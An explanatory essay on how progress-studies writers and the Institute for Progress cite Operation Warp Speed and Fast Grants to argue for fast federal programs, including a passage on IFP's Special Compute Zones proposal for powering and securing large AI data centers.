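# How progress-studies writers use Operation Warp Speed to argue for fast government AI programs

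## Operation Warp Speed, Fast Grants and the writers who cite them

Operation Warp Speed was a United States government program to develop, manufacture and deliver COVID-19 vaccines. It began in May 2020, and Americans received the first doses that December, although a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop. Writers in the progress studies movement cite the program as proof that the federal government can move fast. Some of them now use it to argue for federal programs on AI computing, energy, science and security. Their underlying concern is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do.

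Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen named progress studies in a 2019 essay in *The Atlantic*, which called for research into what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. Collison runs the payments company Stripe, which he founded with his brother John. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University, where he heads the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and its grant program, Emergent Ventures. Money from Charles and David Koch helped create Mercatus, and Peter Thiel's foundation gave Emergent Ventures its first $1 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*.

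The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank founded by Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp, turns the movement's ideas into policy proposals. It also publishes *Statecraft*, in which Santi Ruiz interviews officials about how they got things done in government. Stripe owns *Works in Progress*, a magazine on similar themes. The people in this movement form a small circle, and some of the research on Warp Speed comes from within it. Stapp and his IFP colleague Arielle D'Souza wrote one of the main economic analyses, *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, with Hoyt and another Dartmouth academic. The paper judges the program a remarkable success.

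### How Warp Speed worked

The government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. The goal was 300 million doses of vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, led the science, and Gustave Perna, an Army general with a background in logistics, ran operations. Robert Kadlec, one of the program's architects, told D'Souza and colleagues that its model was the Manhattan Project, which had built plants for three ways of enriching uranium before anyone had finished testing the methods.

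Warp Speed's leaders hedged in the same way. They backed six vaccine candidates on three platforms, which are general techniques that developers can adapt to a new virus. Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech used messenger RNA, which gives human cells the code for the coronavirus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered the code inside an altered virus that cannot reproduce. Novavax and the partners Sanofi and GSK injected the protein itself, a technique already used in the hepatitis B vaccine. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the selection criteria. A candidate needed strong animal or early human data and had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020. Its maker had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million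 doses by mid-2021.

Vaccine companies normally develop vaccines one stage at a time, partly to limit their losses. Each stage is expensive, especially the later ones, so a company waits for one result before paying for the next stage. Warp Speed moved much of that financial risk to taxpayers, mainly through advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a product before it exists or has approval. According to the Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), every agreement except Pfizer's committed the government to buy doses even if the Food and Drug Administration never authorized them. Many of these deals relied on Other Transaction Authority, which lets agencies sign agreements outside the usual procurement and grant rules. By the end of 2020, agreements under this authority accounted for about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion the government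 had committed, according to GAO's *The Funding*. GAO also cautioned that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

With buyers in place, companies began at-risk manufacturing, which means they built production capacity and started large-scale production while trials were still testing whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless. The program accepted that risk so that doses would be ready on the day of authorization.

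The trials also overlapped. A phase 1 trial tests basic safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers; phase 2 checks for signs of effectiveness and short-term side effects in dozens to hundreds of people; phase 3 tests safety and effectiveness in a much larger group. Companies combined phases or ran them concurrently, and some did certain animal studies alongside human trials. Officials helped prepare phase 3 sites while companies were still applying to begin phase 1. According to the Institute for Progress, the FDA's review between phases 2 and 3, which can take up to six months, took about three weeks. GAO found that every company still gathered initial safety and antibody data from a small group before moving to large-scale human studies.

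The program's remaining element was coordination. Its board could make decisions without White House clearance, which the program's admirers attribute largely to the emergency. Each vaccine had its own team of specialists from government and industry, and every agency except the FDA had to inform the team's leader before contacting the manufacturer. To get scarce materials, officials used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize certain orders and expand the supply of critical goods. By December 2020, they had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department expedited visas for technicians who could install equipment from overseas.

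### Results and costs

The FDA authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, after each showed about 95 percent efficacy in trials. The first shots outside a trial came on December 14. Four of the six candidates eventually won authorization or approval in the United States.

Production went less well. D'Souza and colleagues write that companies had delivered only 63 million doses by the end of January 2021. GAO, their source, gives 63.7 million doses "released", meaning they had passed quality checks and were ready for distribution. That was about 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide by the end of March. Factories lacked capacity and trained staff, and some waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. People interviewed for GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) said that states often did not know how many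 doses they would get or when. The pace then picked up, and by March 27 providers had given about 147.8 million doses.

Whether Warp Speed met its target depends on which target is used. The first doses arrived on time, but the full 300 million doses came later. The Institute for Progress describes the goal as at least one safe and effective vaccine, ready for manufacture at scale and national distribution by the end of 2020, which is easier to meet than the official goal.

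Estimates of Operation Warp Speed's cost vary because they use different measures of spending and different dates. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported at least $10 billion in obligations, or legally binding commitments, by mid-October 2020, under contracts with an estimated total value of at least $18 billion. GAO reported about $13 billion in obligations at the end of December 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. By then the new administration had dropped the Warp Speed name but kept the partnership. Before any vaccine was approved, Perna told CBS News that the bill might reach $26 billion. The Institute for Progress uses the $13 billion figure. D'Souza and colleagues use $18 billion, which is $21 billion in 2023 dollars.

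Both IFP analyses put the pandemic's cost to the United States at about $26 billion a day, so Operation Warp Speed would have paid for itself at any of these prices if it ended the pandemic even a day or so sooner.

The Institute for Progress credits Warp Speed with saving 140,000 American lives between December 2020 and May 2021. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate of 235,000 deaths averted, which is compatible with the first figure because it covers the first ten months of the rollout. At the official value of $11.3 million per life, the larger figure comes to $2.7 trillion. Both figures measure the effect of the vaccines, but some vaccine would probably have reached Americans later without Warp Speed. The program's own contribution is the difference in lives saved between the actual rollout and that slower one, which neither figure measures separately.

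### The Pfizer contract

Pfizer's vaccine was the first to reach the American public. Pfizer took no research money from Warp Speed, but it had a purchase contract. According to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, the government would own the first 100 million doses, and Pfizer would deliver them if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine after a large phase 3 trial. Valverde (2020), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, contrasted this with the agreements for Moderna and others, which included money for research and development. The Congressional Research Service put Pfizer's contract at $5.97 billion after later purchases.

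Warp Speed did not pay to develop the first vaccine, Pfizer's, but Pfizer still belongs in the story because a multibillion-dollar order that depends only on success is a strong reason to invest in factories early. Economists call this pull funding, where the money arrives only if the product works, as opposed to push funding, such as a research grant, which pays for the attempt. Pfizer's contract was almost entirely pull funding. Moderna, a smaller company that could not carry the same risks, got research money as well as a commitment to buy its doses whether or not the FDA authorized them. Both vaccines reached Americans in the same month. The episode is good evidence that large federal commitments can accompany rapid vaccine development, but weaker evidence about which kind of commitment was responsible for the speed.

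### Fast Grants

While the federal government was assembling Warp Speed, Collison and Cowen started Fast Grants, a far smaller experiment. Stiffman (2023) reports in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* that they conceived it in a five-minute phone call in March 2020. Leading virologists had told the two men that they were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect existing grants to the new virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. Collison and Cowen opened Fast Grants in early April with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, through the Mercatus Center.

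Fast Grants, like Operation Warp Speed, took its model from the Second World War. Its *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* quotes Vannevar Bush's memoir, in which he recalled that his wartime research committee could review a project within a week and authorize it the next day. Fast Grants' donors came largely from the technology industry and included the Collison brothers, Elon Musk, Jack Dorsey, Reid Hoffman, Schmidt Futures and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

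Scientists who already ran a lab and were working on COVID-19 could apply to Fast Grants for $10,000 to $500,000 with a form that took less than half an hour. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, divided up the applications. At least three read every funded proposal, but strong support from one or two was enough. In the first round, applicants got a decision within 48 hours. Grantees could change their research plans freely as long as they kept working on COVID-19, and in return they posted their papers openly and sent a one-paragraph update each month.

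The founders of Fast Grants had expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 in the first week. The first round committed about $21 million across 127 awards, by Inside Philanthropy's count. For the second round, in July, the organizers gave themselves 14 days to review applications, because the obvious projects were under way and the remaining ones deserved closer study. In all, Fast Grants raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications, a success rate of roughly 4 percent.

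Collison, Cowen and Hsu surveyed their grantees and published the results with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those who responded, 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said the grant had sped them up by a few months. On science funding in general, 57 percent said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78 percent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing money freely. The respondents had just received money from the people surveying them, and the founders did not report how many replied. The founders did discount the 64 percent figure, conceding that most grantees might have found funding eventually. Their best guess was that Fast Grants had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months,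 and they wrote that it had not changed the vaccine timeline.

Some Fast Grants projects mattered. A Yale team showed that saliva tests for COVID-19 could work as well as nasal swabs, at a time when swabs were scarce. Funding for sequencing labs helped increase US tracking of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, recounts that the largest grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada, who reported from a trial that the antidepressant fluvoxamine cut hospital admissions by up to 30 percent. In May 2022, the FDA nonetheless declined to authorize the drug for COVID-19.

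The Fast Grants founders' main disappointment was with US trials of existing drugs. They funded a number of these trials, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. Fast funding did not help when a project still needed someone else's approval, and Warp Speed's leaders had far more power over what happened after they awarded funding.

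### The case against fast funding

Most critics accept that Fast Grants suited an emergency but object to making it the norm. Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, call it a successful pandemic response but argue that wide adoption would seriously harm transparency and equity and would be unlikely to bring the promised gains in creativity and efficiency. According to InfluenceWatch, several research scientists doubted that such hasty review could yield well-designed studies (citing a 2020 *Washington Post* article), and other critics worried that it favored researchers with prominent backgrounds over young ones (citing a 2020 *Vox* article).

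The founders did not answer these critics by name, but their retrospective addresses many of the same points. They admitted that they had put identifying promising projects quickly ahead of "perfection or fairness", and they did not recommend 48-hour decisions in all circumstances. But they doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many of their choices. They also reported that a large fraction of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions, although reviewers gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution. This surprised them, and they took it as a sign that even elite labs were short of money, but it fits the critics' worry about prestige at least as well. One of the funders said in The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants* that there was a plan to publicize the second round of money specifically to women and scientists of color.

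Another doubt is whether governments could copy the model at all. In *Fast grants and the economics of subsidizing science* (2021), the economist John Cochrane asked why public agencies had not already done so and suggested that incentives were the reason. An agency that gives away taxpayers' money has to guard against fraud and favoritism, and he saw no sign that anyone rewards it for speed. He added that Fast Grants backed people with reputations, which they must have earned under some other system. Mills, the largest beneficiary of Fast Grants, was also skeptical. He told Borthwick that the approach works only under leaders who want to disrupt a system, and that handing it to the staff of Canada's national health research funder would not make them innovative.

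The National Science Foundation has made rapid grants since 1990, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). These grants skip outside peer review and usually pay within a month, while a typical federal science grant spends 9 to 12 months in review, according to *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH* from the Institute for Progress (IFP). The grants are small, capped at $200,000 in the main program, but they suggest that a federal agency can move quickly when Congress gives it the authority. IFP's writers draw a similar lesson from Warp Speed.

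Collison, Cowen and Hsu drew a similar contrast in 2021. Most of their a16z article criticizes institutions that carried on as usual through a disaster, including universities, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and, for its slowness on rapid tests, the FDA. They made an exception for Warp Speed, which they called "an excellent and successful example of bold action and also institutional courage," and stressed that the NIH and the FDA had both taken part in it. They also credited slower public funding, since three NIH grants to the University of Texas at Austin before 2020 had yielded the stabilized spike protein used in both the Moderna and BioNTech vaccines. The article is about how to fund science and does not propose a Warp Speed for AI.

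## When its admirers think Warp Speed can be repeated

Advocates have called for a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease, carbon removal and other problems. The people who have studied the program most closely doubt many of these ideas. Arielle D'Souza wrote in a 2023 Institute for Progress (IFP) essay that the Warp Speed model would fail a cost-benefit test for most problems. Alex Azar, the health secretary who commissioned the program, worried in an interview published by *Statecraft* that the public thinks it is repeatable at all. Azar is not a progress studies writer, but he was speaking at a conference that IFP co-hosted. The third account is an academic chapter that D'Souza wrote with Kendall Hoyt, Christopher Snyder and Alec Stapp.

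### What could carry over

D'Souza identifies four features that other federal programs could borrow. Warp Speed had a clear commercial goal, so officials could tell companies exactly what to make and by when, and nobody had to wait for a scientific breakthrough. It shaped the market with purchase commitments and other funding. It coordinated the whole government through one team, whose leaders discouraged members from invoking their home agencies in meetings. And it streamlined regulation by finding and shortening the slowest procedural steps.

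D'Souza uses a story from the founders of Fast Grants to show why coordination matters. One group working on a vaccine against many coronavirus variants had to postpone its primate trial until September because US Customs had delayed its monkeys. She argues that someone needs the authority to tell Customs to hurry.

She treats other features as specific to the pandemic: direct access to the White House through Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser; the Army's logistics; and equipping factories before trials had finished. This division is debatable. The team's authority over other agencies came largely from the crisis, and D'Souza herself says such coordination is rare without one. She also says future programs may not need to equip factories so early, but the later chapter lists this as one of the main reasons for Warp Speed's success. A program with only her four features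 would lack much of what made the original fast.

Azar thinks Warp Speed can be repeated only where the science is ready. He says the program was about execution, not discovery. Its planners had more than a hundred vaccine projects to choose from, and they knew a vaccine was feasible because people's own immune systems could defeat the virus. He describes the rest as "brute force." Researchers still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's, so he would support a Warp Speed for it only after they had settled the cause and found a mechanism for treating it. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu 2023), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, likewise advises checking the state of the fundamental science first. But the line between execution and discovery was less sharp in 2020 than Azar suggests, since he says in the same interview that the messenger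 RNA platform was "totally unproven" at the time.

He is more pessimistic about funding. In 2020 he could tell his planners to ignore cost because the government had already spent $2 trillion on COVID relief. In the mid-2000s, by his account, he had failed to get $7.1 billion for pandemic flu through Congress, even though he worked directly with its leaders. He thinks a separate request for Warp Speed would also have failed, because the White House budget office would never have sent it to Congress. The office would have expected lawmakers to add unrelated spending to the $26 billion bill until it reached half a trillion dollars. If he is right, the market-shaping money on D'Souza's list is among the hardest features to reproduce without a crisis.

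### Five tests for a mission

D'Souza and colleagues call Warp Speed an innovation mission, a large, time-limited government program to produce one defined new technology. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are earlier examples. They distinguish it from an infrastructure mission, such as the interstate highways, which builds or deploys technology that already exists. A problem deserves an innovation mission, they argue, if it meets five tests:

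- **National importance.** The harm is large, and leaders are willing to make the problem a top priority.
- **Time sensitivity.** Losses mount by the week, often with a deadline after which the technology loses much of its value. Without that pressure, it is cheaper to try the best idea first and pay for others only if it fails.
- **Uncommon coordination.** The work needs several agencies and industries to act together under one command.
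- **A well-defined technological goal.** Officials can describe the product they want, and the basic science is already in place.
- **An inadequate commercial market.** Companies would earn far less from the technology than it is worth to society, or would gain little by delivering it sooner.

The test of a defined goal applies Azar's point to the scale that NASA and the Defense Department use to rate technologies, from 1 for basic research to 9 for those in everyday use. D'Souza and colleagues think missions suit technologies in the middle of this range, and they put mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. During the Second World War, a US commission developed the country's first licensed flu vaccine in under two years because scientists had been laying the groundwork since the 1930s. Crash programs against anthrax and other less familiar germs failed.

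For the market test, they cite an estimate that early COVID-19 vaccine capacity was worth $5,800 to the world per course of vaccination; the United States paid at most $40 a course.

D'Souza and colleagues apply the tests to two further problems, with opposite results.

| Test | Alzheimer's treatment | Carbon removal |
|---|---|---|
| National importance | Yes, worth trillions of dollars | Yes |
| Time sensitivity | Less than a pandemic | Yes, to avoid the worst warming |
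| Uncommon coordination | No need for a whole-of-government effort | Yes, dozens of federal offices |
| Defined goal | Doubtful, more basic research may come first | Yes, tons removed at a set price |
| Inadequate market | No, a cure would sell extremely well | Yes, almost all the benefit goes to others |

Carbon removal is a harder case than the table suggests. The four propose removing a billion tons a year by 2030 for less than $100 a ton, and six billion tons a year by 2050. But they define an urgent problem as one of current concern, not "looming on a distant horizon," and they compare missions to a sprint, which no runner can sustain. A program lasting 25 years would need permanent institutions of a kind Warp Speed never built.

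D'Souza's 2023 suggestion, a resilient electrical grid, doesn't fit the later tests well either. Grids rely mostly on existing technology, so building a resilient one would be closer to an infrastructure mission. Purchase commitments and faster permits might still help, but backing several competing inventions at once would matter less.

The tests rest on economic reasoning and a few cases, and nobody has checked them against a full record of successful and failed missions. To find past missions, D'Souza and colleagues asked the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet for important government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline, then removed poor fits and anything under $1 billion. One of the seven innovation missions left on their list, the Strategic Defense Initiative, cost $63 billion in 2023 dollars and ended without putting a missile shield in space, but they do not examine why.

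Warp Speed's work on COVID-19 tests and treatments is a closer comparison because it took place in the same emergency with many of the same tools. Its record was mixed. The United States was slower than South Korea to roll out testing, although a federal program eventually helped bring more than 840 million tests to market. The government also paid for large-scale production of antibody treatments before trials had ended, but they soon became less effective as the virus evolved. The same methods could therefore disappoint even in a crisis, but these efforts also had smaller budgets and looser management than the vaccine program, so the disappointing results can't be traced to any one missing factor.

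### Choosing vaccines and paying for them

Much of the chapter's case for spending heavily rests on a probability calculation. Suppose the government can back four vaccines and wants the best chance that at least one works. In the chapter's example, the four most promising candidates each have a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3 percent.

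But three of the four use inactivated virus, and if that technique does not work against COVID-19, all three fail together. The economic model behind the example includes the risks that no vaccine can work, that a whole platform fails, and that a single candidate fails. Counting the shared risks lowers the chance of at least one success to 63.1 percent.

Replacing one of the three inactivated-virus vaccines with an mRNA candidate raises the portfolio's chance of success again, to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA candidate's own chance is only 21.6 percent. The weaker candidate improves the portfolio because it is less likely to fail at the same time as the others. For every $1 trillion of harm that a vaccine would prevent, a gain of 2.7 percentage points is worth $27 billion on average, which is more than most estimates of what Warp Speed cost.

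Each additional candidate adds less. A portfolio of twenty vaccines has an 87.3 percent chance of at least one success, of which the twentieth adds only 0.2 percentage points. Warp Speed's portfolio contained no inactivated-virus vaccines, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and are not the program's real odds.

A second calculation compares the cost of pull funding, which rewards success, with that of push funding, which covers companies' costs whether or not they succeed. In the example, two vaccine candidates each need $1 billion of investment, and one has a 50 percent chance of success while the other has 10 percent. Under pull funding, a company invests only if the reward multiplied by its chance of success covers its costs, so the first company needs a reward of at least $2 billion and the second needs at least $10 billion. To attract both with a single offer, the government must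 promise $10 billion for each success. Its expected bill is $10 billion × (0.5 + 0.1), or $6 billion. Under push funding, it covers both companies' costs for $2 billion.

The difference arises entirely because the government makes every company the same offer. If it could promise each company its own break-even reward, pull funding would also cost an expected $2 billion. The other $4 billion is a windfall for the stronger company. Governments rarely know the odds well enough to tailor rewards, so overpayment is a real problem. But the example also favors push funding by leaving out the risks that officials will mistake hopeless developers for serious ones and that companies will inflate their costs. Push funding also gives companies less reason to turn an approved vaccine into millions of usable doses. D'Souza and colleagues cite earlier research, which Snyder co-wrote, recommending that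 the government cover about 85 percent of costs up front and make the rest depend on success.

### Advance commitments and AI

*Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), published in the magazine *Works in Progress*, blames much of the delay on the lack of paying customers and recommends advance market commitments, a form of pull funding. In such a commitment, donors promise to subsidize purchases of a vaccine that does not yet exist, and the vaccine's developer agrees to sell it cheaply. Poorer countries must pay a small part of the price, so the developer earns nothing from a vaccine they do not want.

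The article's main evidence is a $1.5 billion commitment that five governments and the Gates Foundation launched in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Three vaccines qualified. In eligible countries, vaccination rates caught up with global levels five years faster than they did for rotavirus, whose vaccine had no such commitment. But suitable pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials, so the comparison is better evidence about production and delivery than about invention. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim examined both this commitment and Warp Speed's contracts in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. They found the method very promising but concluded that it needs other policies alongside it.

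The malaria article mentions neither Warp Speed nor AI. Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* summarizes a later *Works in Progress* guide by Nan Ransohoff, who cites Warp Speed's purchase orders as an example. The magazine does not appear to have published anything that applies Warp Speed to AI, though a reader commented under Stan's summary that a group was considering an advance market commitment for "AI safety" credits.

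Writing that contract would be difficult. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) suggest policymakers ask whether they can describe the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and identify the people best able to find it. Snyder co-wrote the paper, as did Matthew Esche and Caleb Watney of IFP. The paper uses AI safety as its example of a problem that officials can describe but whose solution they can't specify, since nobody can yet say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one.

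In that situation, Clancy and colleagues rule out advance market commitments and prizes for reaching a fixed target. If officials can identify capable teams, they recommend research contracts, joint ventures or a managed research program that can change direction as results come in. If officials cannot, they could still offer a prize for the best entry. Even where an advance market commitment would suit the problem, federal budget rules make it difficult, because agencies generally cannot hold money for a payout many years away. A Warp Speed for some narrower AI goal may still be possible, but its sponsors would have to define that goal well enough to put it in a contract.

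### After the emergency

Warp Speed lasted less than a year in its original form. Slaoui left in February 2021, and D'Souza and colleagues write that the operation quickly became a more ordinary bureaucracy, which struggled to coordinate vaccines for new variants. They think missions usually end this way, because people accept unusual demands in a crisis and stop accepting them when it passes. The same thing happened to the office that ran American research in the Second World War.

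Project NextGen, a Biden administration program, later funded trials of improved COVID-19 vaccines. Azar did not consider it a continuation of Warp Speed, because it came with no commitment to buy anything. The second Trump administration began phasing out the trials. In April 2025, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS agency that funds defenses against health emergencies, ordered GeoVax to stop work on one, according to Roll Call's *HHS phases out mRNA vaccine trials for COVID-19, bird flu* (2025). In May, HHS revoked Moderna's nearly $600 million contract to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

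On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. A few contracts in their final stages could continue, and the decision did not affect the department's other uses of mRNA. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines failed to protect effectively against infections like COVID-19 and flu. TechTarget countered that research has conclusively shown mRNA vaccines to be safe and effective at preventing the worst outcomes of COVID-19, including hospitalization and death. Roll Call notes that Trump has credited Warp Speed with saving millions of lives.

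The cuts made Warp Speed harder to repeat. "You can't just turn this all back on," the virologist Angela Rasmussen warned in Healthbeat's *In axing mRNA contracts, Trump delivers another blow to U.S. biosecurity* (2025), published after the Moderna cancellation.

Political support seems to protect a program more than permanent status does. BARDA is a permanent agency, and that did not make it safer than a temporary mission. When the administration asked for $27.9 billion for the National Institutes of Health, a cut of about 40 percent, Congress provided $48.7 billion, according to BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026).

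### Accountability and permanent capacity

Another objection is that Warp Speed moved fast by setting aside rules that exist for good reasons. D'Souza and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that officials and executives put up with "short-term subversions of authority" more readily when the exceptions are temporary. That defense works for a one-year vaccine program but not for a decades-long mission.

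Azar replies that Warp Speed was more accountable than ordinary grants in one important respect, because a purchase contract can set a price, quantity and delivery date, while a grant usually sets none of these. He and Kadlec began the work that led to Warp Speed after BARDA gave a drug company a grant of half a billion dollars. He also says that he kept the senior Democratic and Republican appropriators in both chambers informed throughout. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody was watching the results, but it answers GAO's concern about transparency less well, since private briefings for a few members of Congress do not let the public or rival companies judge the terms of a deal.

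Warp Speed also kept an outside check, because the FDA still required large trials. D'Souza suggests that a future program might target the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental review of federal actions, because it imposes an arduous process without demanding any particular outcome. That makes NEPA a poor parallel to drug regulation. The FDA could speed up its process and still hold companies to a standard of evidence, but NEPA sets no comparable standard for projects to meet. Other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, would still limit pollution, but shorter reviews would give the public less chance to learn about a project's effects before the government approved it.

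If crash programs are hard to sustain, governments could instead build the capacity to act quickly before they need it, though Azar thinks this is difficult. Warp Speed borrowed its logistics and much of its contracting skill from the Defense Department, and he attributes that help largely to his friendship with Mark Esper, the defense secretary, who offered him the whole department. Future secretaries may not get along so well. Yet Azar opposes building a duplicate operation inside HHS, because staff who spend years waiting for a pandemic lose their skills, while the military uses the same skills every day. He would rather have a standing plan for borrowing the military's skills, whoever is in charge. Kadlec, who was in the audience, agreed. The Biden administration instead chose to bring more of the work inside HHS.

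A bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8447, takes the idea of permanent capacity further. It would set a national goal of being able, within three years, to deliver the first doses of a flu vaccine within 12 weeks after a potential pandemic strain emerges. Health officials would have six months to publish a plan. The target is as concrete as Warp Speed's, but Congress would have to pay for it before a pandemic began, when Azar thinks Congress is least likely to do so.

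## Compute and energy in the Special Compute Zones proposal

The most direct use of Warp Speed in AI infrastructure policy is a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP) for Special Compute Zones, areas of the United States where the government would speed up power and permits for very large AI data centers in return for strong security. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote it as the last part of a series. The series overview, IFP's *Compute in America* (2024), set the goals of building AI's computing infrastructure in the United States, powering it with new energy technologies, and developing better ways to protect it.

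Each zone would host clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of connected computers that can work on one task, such as training an AI model. Five gigawatts is the output of several nuclear plants and about 50 times what the largest AI clusters used when the proposal came out. IFP wanted the country to build on this scale within about five years.

To show that such speed is possible, IFP notes that since 2000 new drugs have taken ten years on average to develop, while the first COVID-19 vaccine took nine months, "more than 10x the normal speed." It credits Warp Speed with the difference, which overstates the program's role. The nine months leading up to the vaccine's authorization in December 2020 began in March, two months before the program did, and the vaccine was Pfizer's, which Warp Speed agreed to buy but did not pay to develop.

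IFP also cites examples from energy, which are closer to the task than a vaccine program. In the five years after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, builders started nine American nuclear plants and took four years on average to finish them. China added 25 gigawatts of nuclear capacity between 2014 and 2019. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist's shorter version of the proposal for the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, makes the same case without mentioning Warp Speed. IFP uses the vaccine program to encourage policymakers, but the plan doesn't depend on that example.

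### Why power is the bottleneck

The proposal starts with the price of AI chips. By IFP's figures, building a data center cost about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100, which was then the previous generation of AI chip. That is $11,250 a year over four years, while the electricity to run the chip costs about $552 a year, or about 5 percent as much. An idle hour therefore wastes about $1.28 of equipment to save 6 cents of power. Owners want their chips to run constantly, so they need either firm power (electricity available around the clock) or enough batteries to do the same job.

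Every source of firm power has a drawback. Companies can build an efficient gas plant in as little as three years, but GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Coal plants totaling 35 gigawatts that were due to close by the end of 2029 could stay open, but they pollute heavily and would not meet all the demand. The United States has no factories that can forge the largest nuclear components. Connecting a distant plant often requires a new transmission line, which takes ten years on average. The country was adding about 500 miles of line a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. Permits for plants and lines can take years more.

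IFP thinks these delays also scare off investors, who demand higher returns when they can't predict a project's cost or completion date. NuScale, the first company to win US approval for a small modular reactor design, had a deal to sell 26 percent of a planned plant's output to a group of Utah utilities. When interest rates and the price of materials rose, NuScale asked the utilities to commit to 80 percent at a price about 50 percent higher. They refused, and the project was cancelled. Even gas plants are risky, because they can take up to 20 years to pay for themselves, while the chips they power last about four. The chips' owner can move to a site with cheaper power each time it replaces them.

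### Permits in exchange for security

IFP describes weak security as a market failure. AI companies are racing one another, and one that stops to protect its models against China's best state-backed hackers may fall behind. Yet a thief could run a stolen model for far less than it cost to train. IFP's solution is a trade. The government offers land, permits, financing and priority for scarce equipment, and in return companies commit to security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers. Fist and Datta ask the president to take five actions:

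1. Appoint an AI data center czar to coordinate the agencies and deal with companies.
2. Review federal land, old power plants and other assets to find the best sites.
3. Use the Defense Production Act to get equipment sooner, lend money and shorten permitting.
4. Exclude harmless preparatory work from NEPA's environmental reviews.
5. Start new programs to protect AI data centers from theft and sabotage.

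Warp Speed used the Defense Production Act to give its suppliers' orders priority. IFP would do the same for turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for the steel and other parts they require. It would also use the law's lending powers, which allow the president to act "without regard to the limitations of existing law." Fist and Datta think this clause may let agencies waive NEPA review for the most urgent projects, though they acknowledge that projects under the act have always gone through that review. They also suggest exempting projects from the Endangered Species Act on national security grounds and keeping parts of environmental reviews classified, which would make it harder for opponents to sue.

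The fourth action, which is more modest, concerns federal loans for small reactors. The Energy Department currently cannot release any of a loan until the environmental review is complete, so a company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, licensing and early work before it receives any money. IFP would exempt activities such as design and buying materials, so that the loan could pay for them as the company reached agreed milestones.

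For security, IFP would start with existing federal standards, including the strictest level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors. It considers these insufficient against the most capable attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to advise on design, screen staff, track chip shipments and stage attacks to find weaknesses. IFP does not estimate what these measures would cost, so it is hard to judge whether faster permits would be worth the expense to companies. It has since published a separate proposal for data centers at Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable states.

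### 1,500 geothermal wells

Fist and Datta are most optimistic about enhanced geothermal power. An operator pumps cold water into hot, fractured rock and makes electricity from the heated water that comes back up. In IFP's example, a unit with one injection well and two production wells generates 10 megawatts. A 5-gigawatt cluster would need 500 of these units, or 1,500 wells.

Oil and gas companies could easily drill that many wells. Over five years they drilled enough wells in the main shale regions to supply more than 130 gigawatts at the same output per well, which implies about 39,000 wells. IFP also cites an estimate that 61 percent of oil and gas workers have skills they could use in geothermal.

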